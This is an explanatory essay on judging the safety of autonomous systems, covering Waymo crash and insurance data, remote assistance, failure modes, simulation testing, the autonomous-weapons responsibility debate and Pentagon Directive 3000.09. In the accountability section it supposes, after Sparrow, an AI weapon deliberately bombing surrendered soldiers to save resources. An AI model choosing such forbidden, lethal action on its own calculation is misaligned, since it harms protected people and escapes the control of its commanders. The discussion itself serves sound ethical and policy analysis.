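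Insurance claims are a useful check because claimants have a strong incentive to report their losses. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (Jang, 2026) cites a study of 25.3 million Waymo miles that found nine property damage claims and two injury claims, 88 and 92 percent fewer than for human drivers in the same areas. Because the injury figure is based on two claims against about 25 expected, the plausible range for that reduction is roughly 71 to 99 percent. Compared with people driving recent models, which have better safety equipment, the reductions were still 86 percent for property damage and 90 percent for injury. The reinsurer Swiss Re conducted the study with Waymo, so it is not fully independent, but it reaches a similar answer from a different kind of record.

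### Where the record applies

The benchmark makes the comparison fair where Waymo drives, but it doesn't show how Waymo would perform elsewhere. Waymo excludes freeways from the comparison because it has driven too few miles on them. None of its five areas gets much snow, so an approver in Minneapolis would learn little from the record about driving in January.

Insurers have the same problem when they set a price for robotaxis in a new city. Jang treats it as a question of how much weight, Z, to give a city's own record. In simplified form,

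estimate for the city = Z × its own crash rate + (1 − Z) × the average for all cities

A new city has no record, so Z is zero and the estimate depends entirely on other places. Jang applied a more elaborate version of this method to 648 Waymo crashes in four metropolitan areas and found values of Z between 0.12 and 0.46, so more than half of each estimate came from the pooled data even where Waymo was already operating. Jang also trained a program to judge which cities are similar, but calculated that Waymo would have to operate in about twelve cities before anyone could tell whether this improved the predictions.

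The software changes too. Jang points out that the Waymo system of mid-2023 does not carry the same risk as that of mid-2024, and that any new release might be better or worse than the last. Waymo combines the data from all versions because dividing the miles would leave too few crashes to compare, and it relies on a separate safety process to approve each release. Suppose a new version has driven 5 million miles without a serious-injury crash. Human drivers would have had about one over that distance, so even if the new version were no safer than they are, it would have a 35 percent chance of having none. The new version would have to drive about 14 million miles without such a crash to give 95 percent confidence that it beats the human rate. The whole fleet drives that far in three or four weeks.

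### What the remote staff do

Mary Cummings, an engineering professor and former navy fighter pilot, rejects the claim that AI drives better than people. Cummings (2026) argues in *What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us about Incorporating AI* that no company operates a truly self-driving car, because all of them rely on remote staff who interpret the scene for the car or take control of it. On this view, the cars' driving record partly reflects the work of those staff.

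Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) describes a more limited role for remote agents. A car that meets something confusing sends an agent a question and can then use or reject the answer. The agents do not watch the cars continuously. In February 2026, about 70 were on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars. According to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026), they work from Arizona, Michigan and two cities in the Philippines, and only a crash response team in the United States can move a stopped car.

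Other companies give their staff more control. Tesla, for example, says in a letter published by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) that its operators can, as a last resort, drive a car remotely at up to 10 miles an hour.

Seventy agents could attend to only a small part of Waymo's fleet at once, so people aren't driving the cars from a distance. But the number of agents doesn't show how often the cars need help. Waymo says an exchange typically lasts seconds. If each took 10 seconds and agents spent half their time on them, they could answer about 2.1 million questions a week, or one for every two miles the fleet drives. The real number could be far lower, but nobody outside the companies knows. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, reports that all seven companies the office asked refused to say how often their staff step in.

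Remote agents are too slow to prevent most sudden collisions. A signal takes about 0.15 seconds each way between a car and an American centre, so a car at 30 miles an hour travels 4 metres during the round trip. It travels another 13 metres for every second the agent spends looking at the picture. When a child runs into the road, the car has to brake by itself. In one such case near a school in Santa Monica, a Waymo car travelling at 17 miles an hour braked, hit a child and stopped almost immediately, according to findings by the NTSB, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents. The child had minor injuries. A remote agent then called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb.

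Cummings is therefore right that the driving record reflects the cars and the staff together, though that doesn't make the crash figures false. In *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, the safety engineer Philip Koopman (2026) argues that the safety of this combination is what matters. But because the figures don't measure how the cars would perform alone, an approver can't use them to vouch for a machine that will work where nobody can respond to its requests for help.

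Even when staff are available, they can be overwhelmed if many cars need help at once. In December 2025 a power cut in San Francisco disabled traffic lights, and Waymo's cars sent more requests than the agents could handle. Smith says this contributed to gridlock, and that a federal advisory committee had warned a year earlier about cars failing at dead traffic signals. He adds that the power cut affected only part of one city, and that an earthquake or a mass evacuation would be far worse.

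### Failures that averages hide

An average crash rate does not show how the cars fail. Cummings sorted California's self-driving car crashes from 2023 into four types.

| Type of crash | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Possible false detection | 50% | The car brakes for something that isn't there and another vehicle hits it from behind |
| Unexpected action by someone else | 33% | A pedestrian falls into the car's path |
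| Missed detection | 10% | The car runs into a pole, a gate or a flooded road |
| Planning mistake | 7% | The car sees a cyclist but chooses a path that leads to a collision |

The developers had anticipated only missed detections and planning mistakes, according to Cummings. The other two types, which made up 83 percent of the crashes, emerged after the cars were on real roads.

The largest category is also the least certain, as the word "possible" suggests. Cummings notes that other vehicles hit self-driving cars from behind in half of their crashes, compared with about 30 percent of human crashes, but some of the self-driving cars may have braked for a good reason. A high share also doesn't mean a high rate. In Waymo's figures to June 2026, rear-end crashes account for 88 of about 183 injury crashes, or 48 percent, compared with an expected 17 percent for human drivers. Yet human drivers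 would have had 169 of these crashes over the same distance, almost twice as many. Waymo's share is high because other types of crash fell much further. Injury crashes between vehicles at intersections, for example, fell from an expected 404 to 15. Still, Waymo improves least on human drivers in rear-end crashes, so unnecessary braking remains a reasonable worry.

The Cruise case shows how a rare failure can matter more than its effect on the average suggests. Cummings writes that the car predicted a collision with the pedestrian at least seven seconds in advance, but at first sped up instead of slowing down or sounding its horn. It had no sensors to detect a person underneath it, and although it had seen her moments before and registered an impact, its software no longer accounted for her when it pulled over. She spent almost a year in hospital. Few people who had just watched a woman fall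 in front of them would drive on, though human drivers do occasionally run over things they can't see. A crash table would count this as one serious injury, the same as an injury caused by a driver running a red light.

Some dangerous behaviour does not appear in the crash table. American drivers must stop for a school bus that is letting children on or off with its red lights flashing. In October 2025 federal regulators began investigating Waymo after one of its cars in Georgia failed to stop properly, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026) reports that Texas officials counted at least 19 illegal passes in the first months of the school year. In December Waymo announced a voluntary software recall. It said that recent fixes had been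 enough to improve safety, and refused the Texas authorities' request to suspend service in school districts.

Waymo cars continued to pass school buses illegally after the fixes. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus and sent a remote agent a query about whether it was "a school bus with active signals". According to the NTSB, the agent wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were extended. The agent was in Michigan, so Waymo's use of overseas staff does not explain the mistake. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, so human drivers were breaking the same law. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* reports another illegal pass in Austin on 25 March.

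Nobody was hurt in the January incident, so the injury figures don't include it. An approver who relied on those figures alone would miss a repeated violation that could kill a child and that shared software can spread to every car in the fleet. It makes sense to ask for counts of traffic violations and near misses as well as crashes, and for proof that each fix worked.

### The same kind of test on a weaker system

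Waymo's success does not show that self-driving software in general is safe. At the University of Michigan's Mcity test site, Liu and colleagues tried their proposed outside assessment on Autoware.Universe, free software that many researchers use. The conditions were easy, with daylight, no rain, and city streets with a speed limit of 30 miles an hour.

The first part resembled a driving test, with 14 skills such as following another car or turning left across traffic. The researchers varied the difficulty, ran each case three times in simulation, and failed the software on any skill where it had a collision. It passed 6 of the 14. It never hit a pedestrian who used a crossing, but collided in 79 percent of cases where someone crossed elsewhere. Because the pass mark was strict, the failures included very different results. The software also failed the left turn, where it collided in fewer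 than 3 percent of cases.

In the second part, the software drove about 3,500 laps through simulated traffic. Its estimated crash rate was one every 330 miles, about 1,000 times the rate for human drivers in Michigan. Some crashes happened at roundabouts because the software had right of way and did not yield when other drivers cut in. It also got stuck at a roundabout in one case, and the developers fixed the fault after the researchers reported it.

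Liu and colleagues gave Autoware the exact position of everything around it instead of having it rely on cameras and other sensors. Its crashes therefore came from poor prediction and planning, and perception errors could cause more on a real road. They acknowledge that Autoware may not match a commercial system such as Waymo's.

They also tested a Tesla on the physical track, using a dummy car and a dummy child on moving platforms. It passed all ten cases, which covered two skills. By the same reasoning as the mileage formula, ten passes in a row are consistent with a failure rate as high as 26 percent, because a car that failed that often would still pass all ten about one time in twenty.

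Two self-driving systems can thus differ enormously in safety. A company that wants to sell a driverless bus, a weapon or a police search tool has to show its own record, collected in the conditions where people will use the product.

### Concentrating tests on rare events

Testing a new system by mileage alone is slow because almost all driving is uneventful. Accelerated testing makes dangerous events happen more often in simulation and then corrects the result for their true frequency, a technique statisticians call importance sampling.

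Suppose another driver cuts in dangerously on one trip in 10,000, and the car being tested crashes in one of every 20 such cases and never otherwise. Its true crash rate is one in 200,000 trips, so even a million ordinary trips would produce only about five crashes, but a tester can find the same rate much faster.

1. The simulator makes the dangerous cut-in happen on half of all trips, which is 5,000 times too often.
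2. In 1,000 trips, the car meets about 500 cut-ins and crashes 25 times.
3. The tester counts each crash as 1/5,000 of a crash, giving 25/5,000 = 0.005.
4. Dividing by 1,000 trips gives 0.000005, or one crash in 200,000 trips.

Real traffic contains many kinds of danger, and testers have to decide which to make more common. In *TeraSim*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2025) describe a simulator that uses machine learning to adjust the frequency of events such as jaywalking and failure to give way as the traffic develops. They say it estimates crash rates 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than ordinary simulation. A speed-up of that size would reduce 275 million miles to between 2,750 and 275,000.

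The correction works only if the tester knows how often each event happens. If dangerous cut-ins are twice as common as the tester assumed, the true crash rate in the example is twice the estimate. Liu and colleagues checked their simulated traffic against five years of Michigan crash records. The simulation produced 2.93 crashes per million miles, compared with an actual rate of 3.00, and the types of crash also matched closely. This is good evidence that the simulation is accurate for ordinary human driving, for which large records exist.

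Accelerated testing also can't measure how a car handles an event that nobody put in the simulator. If no simulated pedestrian ever ends up underneath a car, even a million trips won't show what the car does when one is there. Cummings argues that no system that learns from data can be ready for use after simulation alone, and that physical testing was essential for finding failures nobody had expected. A sensible order is to use simulation to reject systems like Autoware, then allow those that pass onto a limited set of roads and expand only as the crash count supports it.

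## Compare the machine with the people it would replace

If an approver refuses a machine, a person makes the decision instead, and people also make mistakes. A machine with a mediocre record may therefore still be the better choice, but even a good record may not be enough if the people it would replace do better.

### Why a formula often beats an expert

Psychologists have long compared two ways of predicting behaviour or diagnosing illness. In clinical prediction, an expert weighs the evidence in their head, while in mechanical prediction, a formula or table combines it by fixed rules. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, by Grove, Zald and colleagues, pooled the results of 136 studies of human health and behaviour. Mechanical prediction was about 10 percent more accurate on average, and substantially better in 33 to 47 percent of the studies, depending on the analysis.

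Human inconsistency explains part of the gap. Suppose a formula predicts correctly, in 80 percent of cases, whether a patient will relapse. A psychiatrist follows the same rule, but in one case in ten he is tired or distracted and gives the opposite answer. He is right in 0.9 × 80 + 0.1 × 20 = 74 percent of cases, because unlike the formula he doesn't always give the same answer to the same facts. Inconsistency may also be why Kleinberg and colleagues' model of New York judges made better bail decisions than the judges did.

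Experts keep an advantage when the formula leaves out something important. A formula that predicts whether defendants will come to court doesn't account for a man who was taken to hospital that morning, but a clerk who hears about it knows he isn't coming. The studies also dealt with predictions that people could check, so they don't support letting software judge how many deaths would be excessive.

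### Soldiers without fear or anger

Ronald Arkin, who designed the ethical governor, makes a similar comparison for war in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*. He concedes that robots won't behave perfectly but argues that they could eventually obey the law of war better than soldiers do. A robot can wait for stronger evidence, has no fear or anger to cloud its judgement, and could combine reports from many sensors faster than a person could. Designers could also avoid giving it the human tendency, under stress, to fit new information to an existing belief. Arkin cites this tendency as a suspected factor in the American warship Vincennes shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988.

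His evidence about soldiers comes mainly from a survey of American soldiers and marines in Iraq, which the US Army Surgeon General's office published in 2006. About 10 percent said they had mistreated civilians by damaging property or by hitting or kicking someone unnecessarily. Seventeen percent agreed that troops should treat all noncombatants as insurgents. Forty-five percent of soldiers and 60 percent of marines did not agree that they would report a comrade who had injured or killed an innocent person.

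These figures show that soldiers could do much better, but they don't include any measurements of robots. Arkin himself lists telling combatants from civilians as one of the unsolved problems, and says it is too early to know whether the work will succeed.

Removing anger might also help less than he hopes. In the survey, troops with high levels of anger were nearly twice as likely to have mistreated civilians as those with low levels. If half the troops were angry and exactly twice as likely as the rest to have mistreated civilians, an overall rate of 10 percent would mean about 13.3 percent among the angry and 6.7 percent among the calm. Even if anger caused the whole difference, removing it would leave two-thirds of the mistreatment.

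Some killing of civilians is deliberate policy. Arkin lists punishing a population and gaining a strategic advantage among the causes. Some soldiers refuse orders to kill civilians, but a robot would carry them out unless its designers had prevented it. Arkin also cites interviews from the Second World War, according to which only 15 percent of men had fired at enemy positions during an engagement. Historians have disputed that figure, but whatever the true number, replacing soldiers with robots would remove the soldiers' reluctance to kill as well as their fear.

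### Choosing the human benchmark

Waymo compares its cars with the average driver, and drunk drivers make that average worse. Suppose people drive drunk for 2 percent of all miles and are 20 times as likely to crash on those miles. If the sober crash rate is 1, the average is 0.98 × 1 + 0.02 × 20 = 1.38. A car that crashes 20 percent less often than average has a rate of 0.8 × 1.38 = 1.10, so it crashes 10 percent more often than a sober driver.

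The choice matters less when the machine's advantage is large. Waymo's rate of injury crashes is 18 percent of the human average. In the same example, that would be 0.18 × 1.38 = 0.25 times the sober rate, or 75 percent below it. Careful drivers would have to be more than five times as safe as the average driver to match Waymo.

The most useful benchmark is whoever would otherwise do the job. A robotaxi often replaces a ride-hailing driver, and Jang mentions a 2024 comparison by Chen and Shladover that included Uber drivers in San Francisco. A weapon should be compared with trained troops who have the same sensors and rules of engagement, not with the worst-behaved unit in Iraq.

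A face search may have no human benchmark, because no detective could compare a picture with 10 million photographs. Without the software, the police would often have no name to pursue, so each innocent person it returns may add to the mistakes detectives already make rather than replace one of them.

### Counting the same things on both sides

American regulators require companies to report many self-driving crashes that would be too minor for a police report. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) shows how hard it is to compare these reports fairly with police records of human crashes. Jang used a language model to sort the companies' descriptions into the crash types used in a national sample of police-reported crashes, and accepted a difference between self-driving and human crashes only if it held under several definitions of a reportable crash.

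Researchers often treat a tow as a sign of a serious crash, but a fleet operator will tow any car that can't resume driving itself, however slight the damage. In 791 of the reported crashes only the self-driving car needed a tow, and in 159 the other party's vehicle did. When Jang counted any tow as a sign of severity, reversing crashes made up about ten times as large a share of driverless crashes as of human ones, but none remained in the driverless group when only tows of the other vehicle counted.

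Empty cars bias the comparison the other way, by making driverless crashes look less harmful. In about 52 percent of driverless crashes, the driverless car had no passenger. Someone was hurt in 28 percent of the driverless crashes that Jang compared and in 66 percent of the human ones. When the driverless car had a passenger, someone was hurt in 44 percent of crashes, so empty cars account for about 42 percent of the gap. This correction is uncertain, since trips with passengers may differ in route, time and speed from trips without them.

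These are shares of crashes, so they don't show how often the cars crash. For that, Jang cites a 2026 study by Teoh and colleagues at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which found that Waymo's driverless cars had 68 percent fewer police-reportable crashes than human drivers in the same areas and years.

A machine can also change how often people take a risk. Suppose soldiers wrongly kill a civilian in 2 percent of attacks and a robot does so in 1 percent. If commanders order 100 attacks when they must risk soldiers' lives but 500 when they can send robots instead, wrongful deaths rise from 2 to 5, even though the robot's error rate is half the soldiers'.

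### Mistakes that people don't make

Driverless cars make fewer of the ordinary mistakes of inattentive drivers. In the more serious rear-end crashes that Jang studied, driverless cars ran into the vehicle ahead about once for every eight times that another vehicle ran into them. For human drivers the ratio was one to one. This comparison may overstate the machine's advantage, because a car that brakes abruptly gets hit from behind more often. Jang found that driverless cars in these crashes were no more likely than human-driven ones to be stationary at impact, but that doesn't rule out abrupt braking, because a car can be hit while it is still slowing down.

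Other figures suggest that driverless cars stop in places where people wouldn't. In collisions between vehicles crossing paths at a junction, the driverless car was standing still in 20 percent of cases, compared with 0.4 percent for human-driven cars.

Cummings describes two such failures by Cruise robotaxis in IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks*. In June 2022 a robotaxi began a left turn and then stopped in the middle of the intersection because it had predicted that an oncoming car would turn, although that car was going too fast to do so. The oncoming car hit it, and passengers in both cars were injured. In March 2023 another robotaxi ran into the back of an articulated bus. Its laser scanner had located the bus correctly, but the software discarded that measurement and relied on an estimate of where the back of an ordinary bus would be. Distracted drivers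 hit buses too, but a driver who was looking at the bus would have seen its rear half.

People find it harder to guard against an unfamiliar mistake than a familiar one, even though it is no worse for its victim. Drivers watch for someone running a red light, but not for a car that stops halfway through a turn. Weapons can also fail in unfamiliar ways. Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, mentions a munition that finds tanks by their acoustic signature. Such a weapon might attack bulldozers in a quarry if they sounded similar, although a soldier who looked would see what they were. The quarry workers would have no reason to expect an attack. An approver therefore needs tests designed around the machine's weaknesses, since a test written for people will miss many of them.

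### Many copies of one mistake

People usually make different mistakes on different days, but copies of a machine can all make the same mistake at once because they share software. Engineers call this a correlated failure.

Suppose 10,000 people each independently make a serious error on one day in 10,000. Together they average one error a day. They make five or more on the same day about once every nine months, and ten or more about once in 25,000 years. If 10,000 copies of a machine replaced them, and all shared a fault that some rare condition triggers on one day in 10,000, the average would still be one error a day. But all 10,000 errors would happen on the same day, on average once every 27 years. Hospitals and courts that could cope with one error a day could not cope with 10,000 at once.

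Real fleets fall between these extremes. If n machines each fail on a given day with probability p, and r is the correlation between the failures of any two, the standard deviation of the daily number of failures is

√(np(1 − p)(1 + (n − 1)r))

For 10,000 machines that each fail one day in 10,000, this is about 1 when r is 0 and about 100 when r is 1. A correlation of 0.01 raises it to about 10.

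A shared fault also makes the earlier mileage formula unreliable, because the formula treats every mile as an independent trial. The faulty machines have a 90 percent chance of getting through their first 1,000 days without an error, which would give the fleet 10 million error-free machine-days. An approver who treated those days as independent would be 95 percent confident that the error rate was below one in 3.3 million, when the true rate is one in 10,000. It therefore helps to ask which unusual conditions the fleet has encountered, as well as how far it has driven.

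One of those conditions arose in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, when a fire at a substation cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses. Fortune (2025) reports that Waymo cars stopped at dark traffic lights with their hazard lights blinking, some in the middle of intersections, while other drivers swerved around them.

According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But a car sometimes sends a remote agent a request to confirm its choice, and these requests caused the backlog described earlier. The company paused its service, instructed the cars to pull over and returned them to their depots in waves.

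Cummings, interviewed in Physics Today's *Q&A* (2026), says the cars gridlocked the city because they were waiting for their operators. Waymo attributes the gridlock mainly to the size of the outage and the number of dark signals. Both accounts cite the delay in getting answers. Human drivers at the same lights decided for themselves, without all depending on one group of agents. Asking for confirmation probably made each car safer on an ordinary day, but during the outage it made them all depend on the same queue.

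Losing the connection altogether could be worse. The outage also knocked out mobile phone networks, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). Cummings describes an earlier traffic jam in which 20 Cruise cars had lost contact with their operations centre.

Shared software also has an advantage. After the outage, Waymo began updating its whole fleet with information about power cuts, whereas human drivers would each have had to learn the lesson separately. Human errors aren't fully independent either, since a bad order can lead a hundred soldiers to commit the same crime. Just under 10 percent of the troops in the Iraq survey said their unit changed the rules of engagement to accomplish a mission.

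For weapons, though, a correction may come too late. If the software mistakes a new model of ambulance for a troop carrier, every copy can make that mistake on the first day the ambulances appear. In police work, the same person may suffer repeatedly. If every force buys the same face recognition software and it mistakes a man for a wanted burglar in one city's search, it will make the same mistake in every other city's.

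### What speed is worth

In a near-collision, reacting sooner is almost always safer. Suppose someone steps out 25 metres ahead of a car that is travelling at 30 miles an hour and can brake at 8 m/s². A machine that reacts in 0.2 seconds stops the car after 14 metres. A driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react hits the person at about 23 miles an hour.

In targeting, the evidence that distinguishes fighters from civilians may appear only if the weapon waits. Suppose a drone finds 80 fighters and 20 civilians and cannot tell them apart. If it fires at once, it kills all 100. If it first watches each man for an hour, it recognises 90 percent of the civilians but mistakes 10 percent of the fighters for civilians, and 30 percent of each group get away during that hour. If it then fires only at the men it takes for fighters, it kills about 80 × 0.9 × 0.7 = 50 fighters and 20 × 0.1 × 0.7 = 1.4 civilians.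 Someone still has to judge whether sparing about 19 civilians is worth letting about 30 more fighters live, and a commander who values only speed never makes that judgement.

Investigators can usually wait as well. In the earlier face search, checking phone records raised the share of correct matches from under 5 percent to about 98 percent. The exception is a case such as a kidnapping, where the victim may die because of an hour's delay.

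Some combat doesn't allow waiting either. Defenders have only seconds to respond to an incoming rocket, and Sparrow expects the time for decisions in air combat to fall below what a person needs. He adds that an enemy can attack the radio link between a weapon and its human supervisor. Once one country has weapons that work without supervision, others will have a strong incentive to build them too, and part of the time pressure on each side would then come from the other's machines. Armies will therefore want fast machines, but a fast decision about a person may still be inaccurate.

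Arkin's best argument relies less on a robot's speed than on the claim that it can risk waiting. Whoever approves the weapon should ask how long it will observe before it fires, and what more it could detect by observing longer.

### Opponents who study the machine

Besides building decoys, an enemy can look for a system's weaknesses by trial and error. Suppose a randomly chosen disguise has a 1 percent chance of fooling a weapon's classifier. An enemy who captures one of the weapons and tests 300 disguises on it in private has a 95 percent chance of finding at least one that works (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). That disguise will fool every weapon that runs the same software.

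Soldiers fall for tricks too, but a disguise that deceives one sentry may not deceive the next, and a soldier who spots it can warn the others the same day. The developer of a fixed system has to discover the failure, change the software and validate it again. Even Waymo needs millions of miles to check a new version, and an army whose enemy invents a new disguise every month could never gather a comparable record.

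An adversary can also cause an error that implicates someone else. A burglar who knows that the police rely on face recognition could wear a realistic mask of another man's face, and a more accurate system would then be more likely to misidentify the burglar as that man.

An approver can partly prepare for such attacks by hiring a separate team to try to defeat the machine, and giving that team the same access an enemy could get. The team should also test the soldiers or detectives the machine would replace, or the comparison will be unfair to the machine.

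### Who answers for a wrongful killing

Even a machine that outperformed people in all these comparisons would leave the accountability gap mentioned at the start. Sparrow imagines a weapon controlled by advanced artificial intelligence that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their arms. The weapon has not malfunctioned, and it may have calculated that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. A human who did this would be tried for a war crime, so Sparrow asks who should be tried when the weapon does it.

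1. The programmers may have warned the buyers that the weapon could choose the wrong targets. The more it learns from experience, the less they can predict or control it, and Sparrow compares them to the parents of children who have left home.
2. The commander accepted a risk by sending the weapon, as an artillery officer does when he fires a shell that may miss. But the more freely the weapon chooses its targets, the less fair it is to punish the commander for its choice.
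3. Nobody can punish the machine, because punishment requires the ability to suffer. A machine that could suffer in the way people do would be a moral person. Sending it to war would then be as serious as sending a soldier.

Sparrow holds that a war can be just only if somebody can be held responsible for the deaths in it. In his view, the relatives of the dead are entitled to know who was responsible and what the reasons were. He concludes that using autonomous weapons is unfair either to the people they kill or to the officer who takes the blame.

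Sparrow's argument covers fewer weapons than its title suggests. He treats the weapons that existed in 2007 much like artillery, and accepts that requiring human approval would avoid the problem in the short to medium term. By his reasoning, a commander can still be held responsible for a system like Iron Dome.

The most direct reply is that commanders remain responsible however independent the weapon becomes. Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who make real choices but cannot fully answer for them. Simpson and Müller (2016), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, use the comparison against him. They have no doubt that Joseph Kony and his adult lieutenants are responsible for the killings carried out by children whom his Lord's Resistance Army abducted and armed. By the same reasoning, anyone who gives a machine a lethal task it isn't competent to do is responsible for the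 result.

Simpson and Müller also separate responsibility from blame. Engineers build a bridge to withstand specified loads and weather, which they call a tolerance level. If rain expected once in 300 years destroys a properly built bridge, nobody is to blame for the deaths. A drug can likewise meet its standard even if one patient in 1,000 has hallucinations. The manufacturer is still responsible because it sold a product it knew could cause harm, but it may not deserve blame. Simpson and Müller apply the same framework to weapons and want public authorities to regulate how companies design and make them.

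A tolerance level requires somebody to count the failures, which is easier for a drug than for an attack. A civilian may also gain nothing from the attack that might kill her, whereas a driver benefits from the bridge that might collapse under him. Simpson and Müller accept that the crucial question is whether risk is redistributed fairly, and argue that some autonomous weapons would do so.

Other replies concern who should take responsibility. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, argues that the military chain of command can solve the problem. Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, suggest that a person of sufficiently high standing could accept "blank check" responsibility. If that person accepts it voluntarily before the weapon is used, this weakens Sparrow's complaint about unfairness to the officer. The promise does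 little for the victims unless the law attaches a real penalty to it.

Part of the dispute is about what responsibility is. Sparrow assumes that it is fair to hold someone responsible only for an act he controlled, while on the blank check view a person can take on responsibility. Oimann and Tollon (2024) argue that the debate repeats older disagreements about responsibility, and that researchers often talk past each other because they leave such assumptions unstated. An approver can refuse any weapon for which no named person has accepted legal liability, even without settling the philosophical question.

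### Whether a machine can hold the authority to kill

The philosopher Peter Asaro claims that the authority to kill cannot pass to something that is not a moral agent, so naming a responsible commander doesn't answer his objection. On this view, a lawful killing requires someone who understands what a life is worth to judge that there is sufficient reason to end this one. A calculation is not such a judgement even if it gives the same answer, just as software that predicted jury verdicts perfectly would not give defendants a trial.

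One reply is that no authority has passed to the machine. *What the present debate about autonomous weapons is getting wrong* (2017) argues that there are "no killer robots, just us". People design the weapon, set its limits and send it out, so they are the ones who kill. This is convincing for a weapon that follows rules its designers wrote. It is less convincing when a network has learned what to attack from examples, because it may select a man unlike anyone people had considered.

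Asaro's objection may also rule out too much. A landmine kills whoever steps on it, and nobody judges whether that person should die. Sparrow condemns anti-personnel mines partly for this reason, and many states have banned them by treaty. But an artillery crew firing at a map reference doesn't judge each person there either, and the law of war allows such fire against military objectives.

The strongest reply appeals to the interests of the potential victims. Suppose soldiers would wrongly kill 20 civilians in a campaign and machines would kill 10. It is hard to explain to the ten people the machines would have spared why they should die so that a moral agent could make the decision. A defender of Asaro can answer that saving more lives doesn't justify every act, since doctors may not kill one patient to save five others with his organs. But that patient is made worse off, whereas a weapon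 that made fewer mistakes might lower the risk for every civilian in the area.

This reply fails if the machine lowers the total by moving the danger from one group to another. Suppose its classifier associated traditional dress with fighters, so that it killed fewer civilians overall but more of those who dressed that way. Those civilians could object that they were put in more danger to make others safer. Whoever approves the machine therefore needs error rates for each group as well as the total.

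Sparrow later reviewed this debate in *Robots and Respect* and concluded that the case for calling autonomous weapons evil in themselves was weaker than critics had sometimes claimed, but still strong enough to support a ban. Someone who agrees with him can reject a weapon without waiting for its test results, but the victims' reply depends on evidence that the weapon kills fewer civilians than soldiers would. Arkin's survey of soldiers cannot provide that evidence.

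## Decide on a weapon that selects its own targets

An American officer who wants to field a weapon that selects its own targets usually needs approval from senior officials twice, before development and before use. They apply Directive 3000.09, a Pentagon policy from 2012. Its latest published version is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which the Pentagon began revising in June 2026.

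### What the American directive requires

The directive requires designers to make sure that a weapon's commanders and operators can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force. It doesn't require a person to approve each attack. For some weapons, that judgment might consist of deciding where and when to switch them on.

A weapon counts as autonomous if it selects its own targets. If an operator chooses a particular formation of enemy tanks and a missile homes in on it, the missile is semi-autonomous. If the operator tells the missile to attack any tank of a certain model, it is autonomous, because the operator has chosen a type of target but not a specific group. That missile might destroy an old tank outside a museum, which no operator would have chosen.

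The approval has five stages.

1. Officials decide whether the weapon is exempt. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt, and so are some supervised defences against missiles and other equipment.
2. Before formal development, the Pentagon's heads of policy and research and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff examine the design, the test plans and a preliminary legal review.
3. Engineers verify the hardware and software, and testers try the weapon in realistic conditions.
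4. Before anyone uses it in operations, the heads of policy and acquisition and the vice chairman examine the test results and a completed legal review. They also confirm that trained operators can understand the weapon and switch it off, and that engineers can reprogram it quickly if it misbehaves.
5. The armed service that owns the weapon then monitors it. A substantial change in its algorithms, targets, surroundings or expected enemy countermeasures requires a new approval.

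The testing rules require weapons to work against "adaptive adversaries", and the directive's definition of failure includes failures caused by decoys, jamming and false signals. A developer therefore can't excuse a wrongful attack by saying that the enemy tricked the weapon.

The rules are much looser about how often a weapon may fail. Developers must reduce unintended attacks to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", but the directive doesn't quantify those levels. It assigns the Pentagon's head of research to oversee minimum thresholds for risk and reliability. The deputy defence secretary can waive the senior review for urgent military need.

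Outsiders can't tell how officials apply these rules. According to Human Rights Watch (2023), the Congressional Research Service said in a 2019 report that it knew of no weapon that had gone through the senior review. A Pentagon spokesperson told DefenseScoop (2023) that the department could not comment on the review of any particular weapon. Breaking Defense (2023) reports that the 2023 version added a flowchart and a working group to guide officials through the process, but no major new limits on development.

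The directive also measures error mainly against what the commander intended. If a commander wrongly believes that a wedding party is a group of fighters, a weapon that attacks the party has done what he intended. Checking whether an intended use is lawful is a separate task.

### The legal review

Article 36 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but Directive 3000.09 also requires a legal review.

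Lawyers usually first ask whether a treaty bans the weapon outright, as treaties ban chemical weapons. They then ask whether it causes unnecessary suffering, and whether a user can aim it at a military objective and limit its effects. For a rifle, they can mostly stop there, because the soldier who fires it has to distinguish fighters from civilians and judge whether the expected civilian harm is excessive.

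An autonomous weapon takes over part of the soldier's task, so the lawyers also have to ask whether it can do that part lawfully where the army will use it. They need to know how often the weapon mistakes civilians for fighters, in what conditions, and who will judge proportionality. They can't learn this by reading the software. In a review, they might approve a weapon for use against warships on the open sea but prohibit it in a harbour full of fishing boats.

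Article 36 sets no maximum error rate for the lawyers who review a weapon. It also doesn't require a state to publish its review or let anybody else inspect it, so a government can approve its own weapon in secret. An approval may not remain valid for long if the software changes. An update that trains a weapon to recognise a new kind of vehicle also changes what it might attack by mistake, so the lawyers need to look at the new test results.

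### Showing fewer than one wrongful attack in 1,000

Suppose an approver wants 95 percent confidence that fewer than 1 in 1,000 of a weapon's attacks will be wrongful. This requires about 3,000 representative trials without a wrongful attack, using the same formula that gave the mileage for cars. If one wrongful attack occurs, the total rises to about 4,700 trials.

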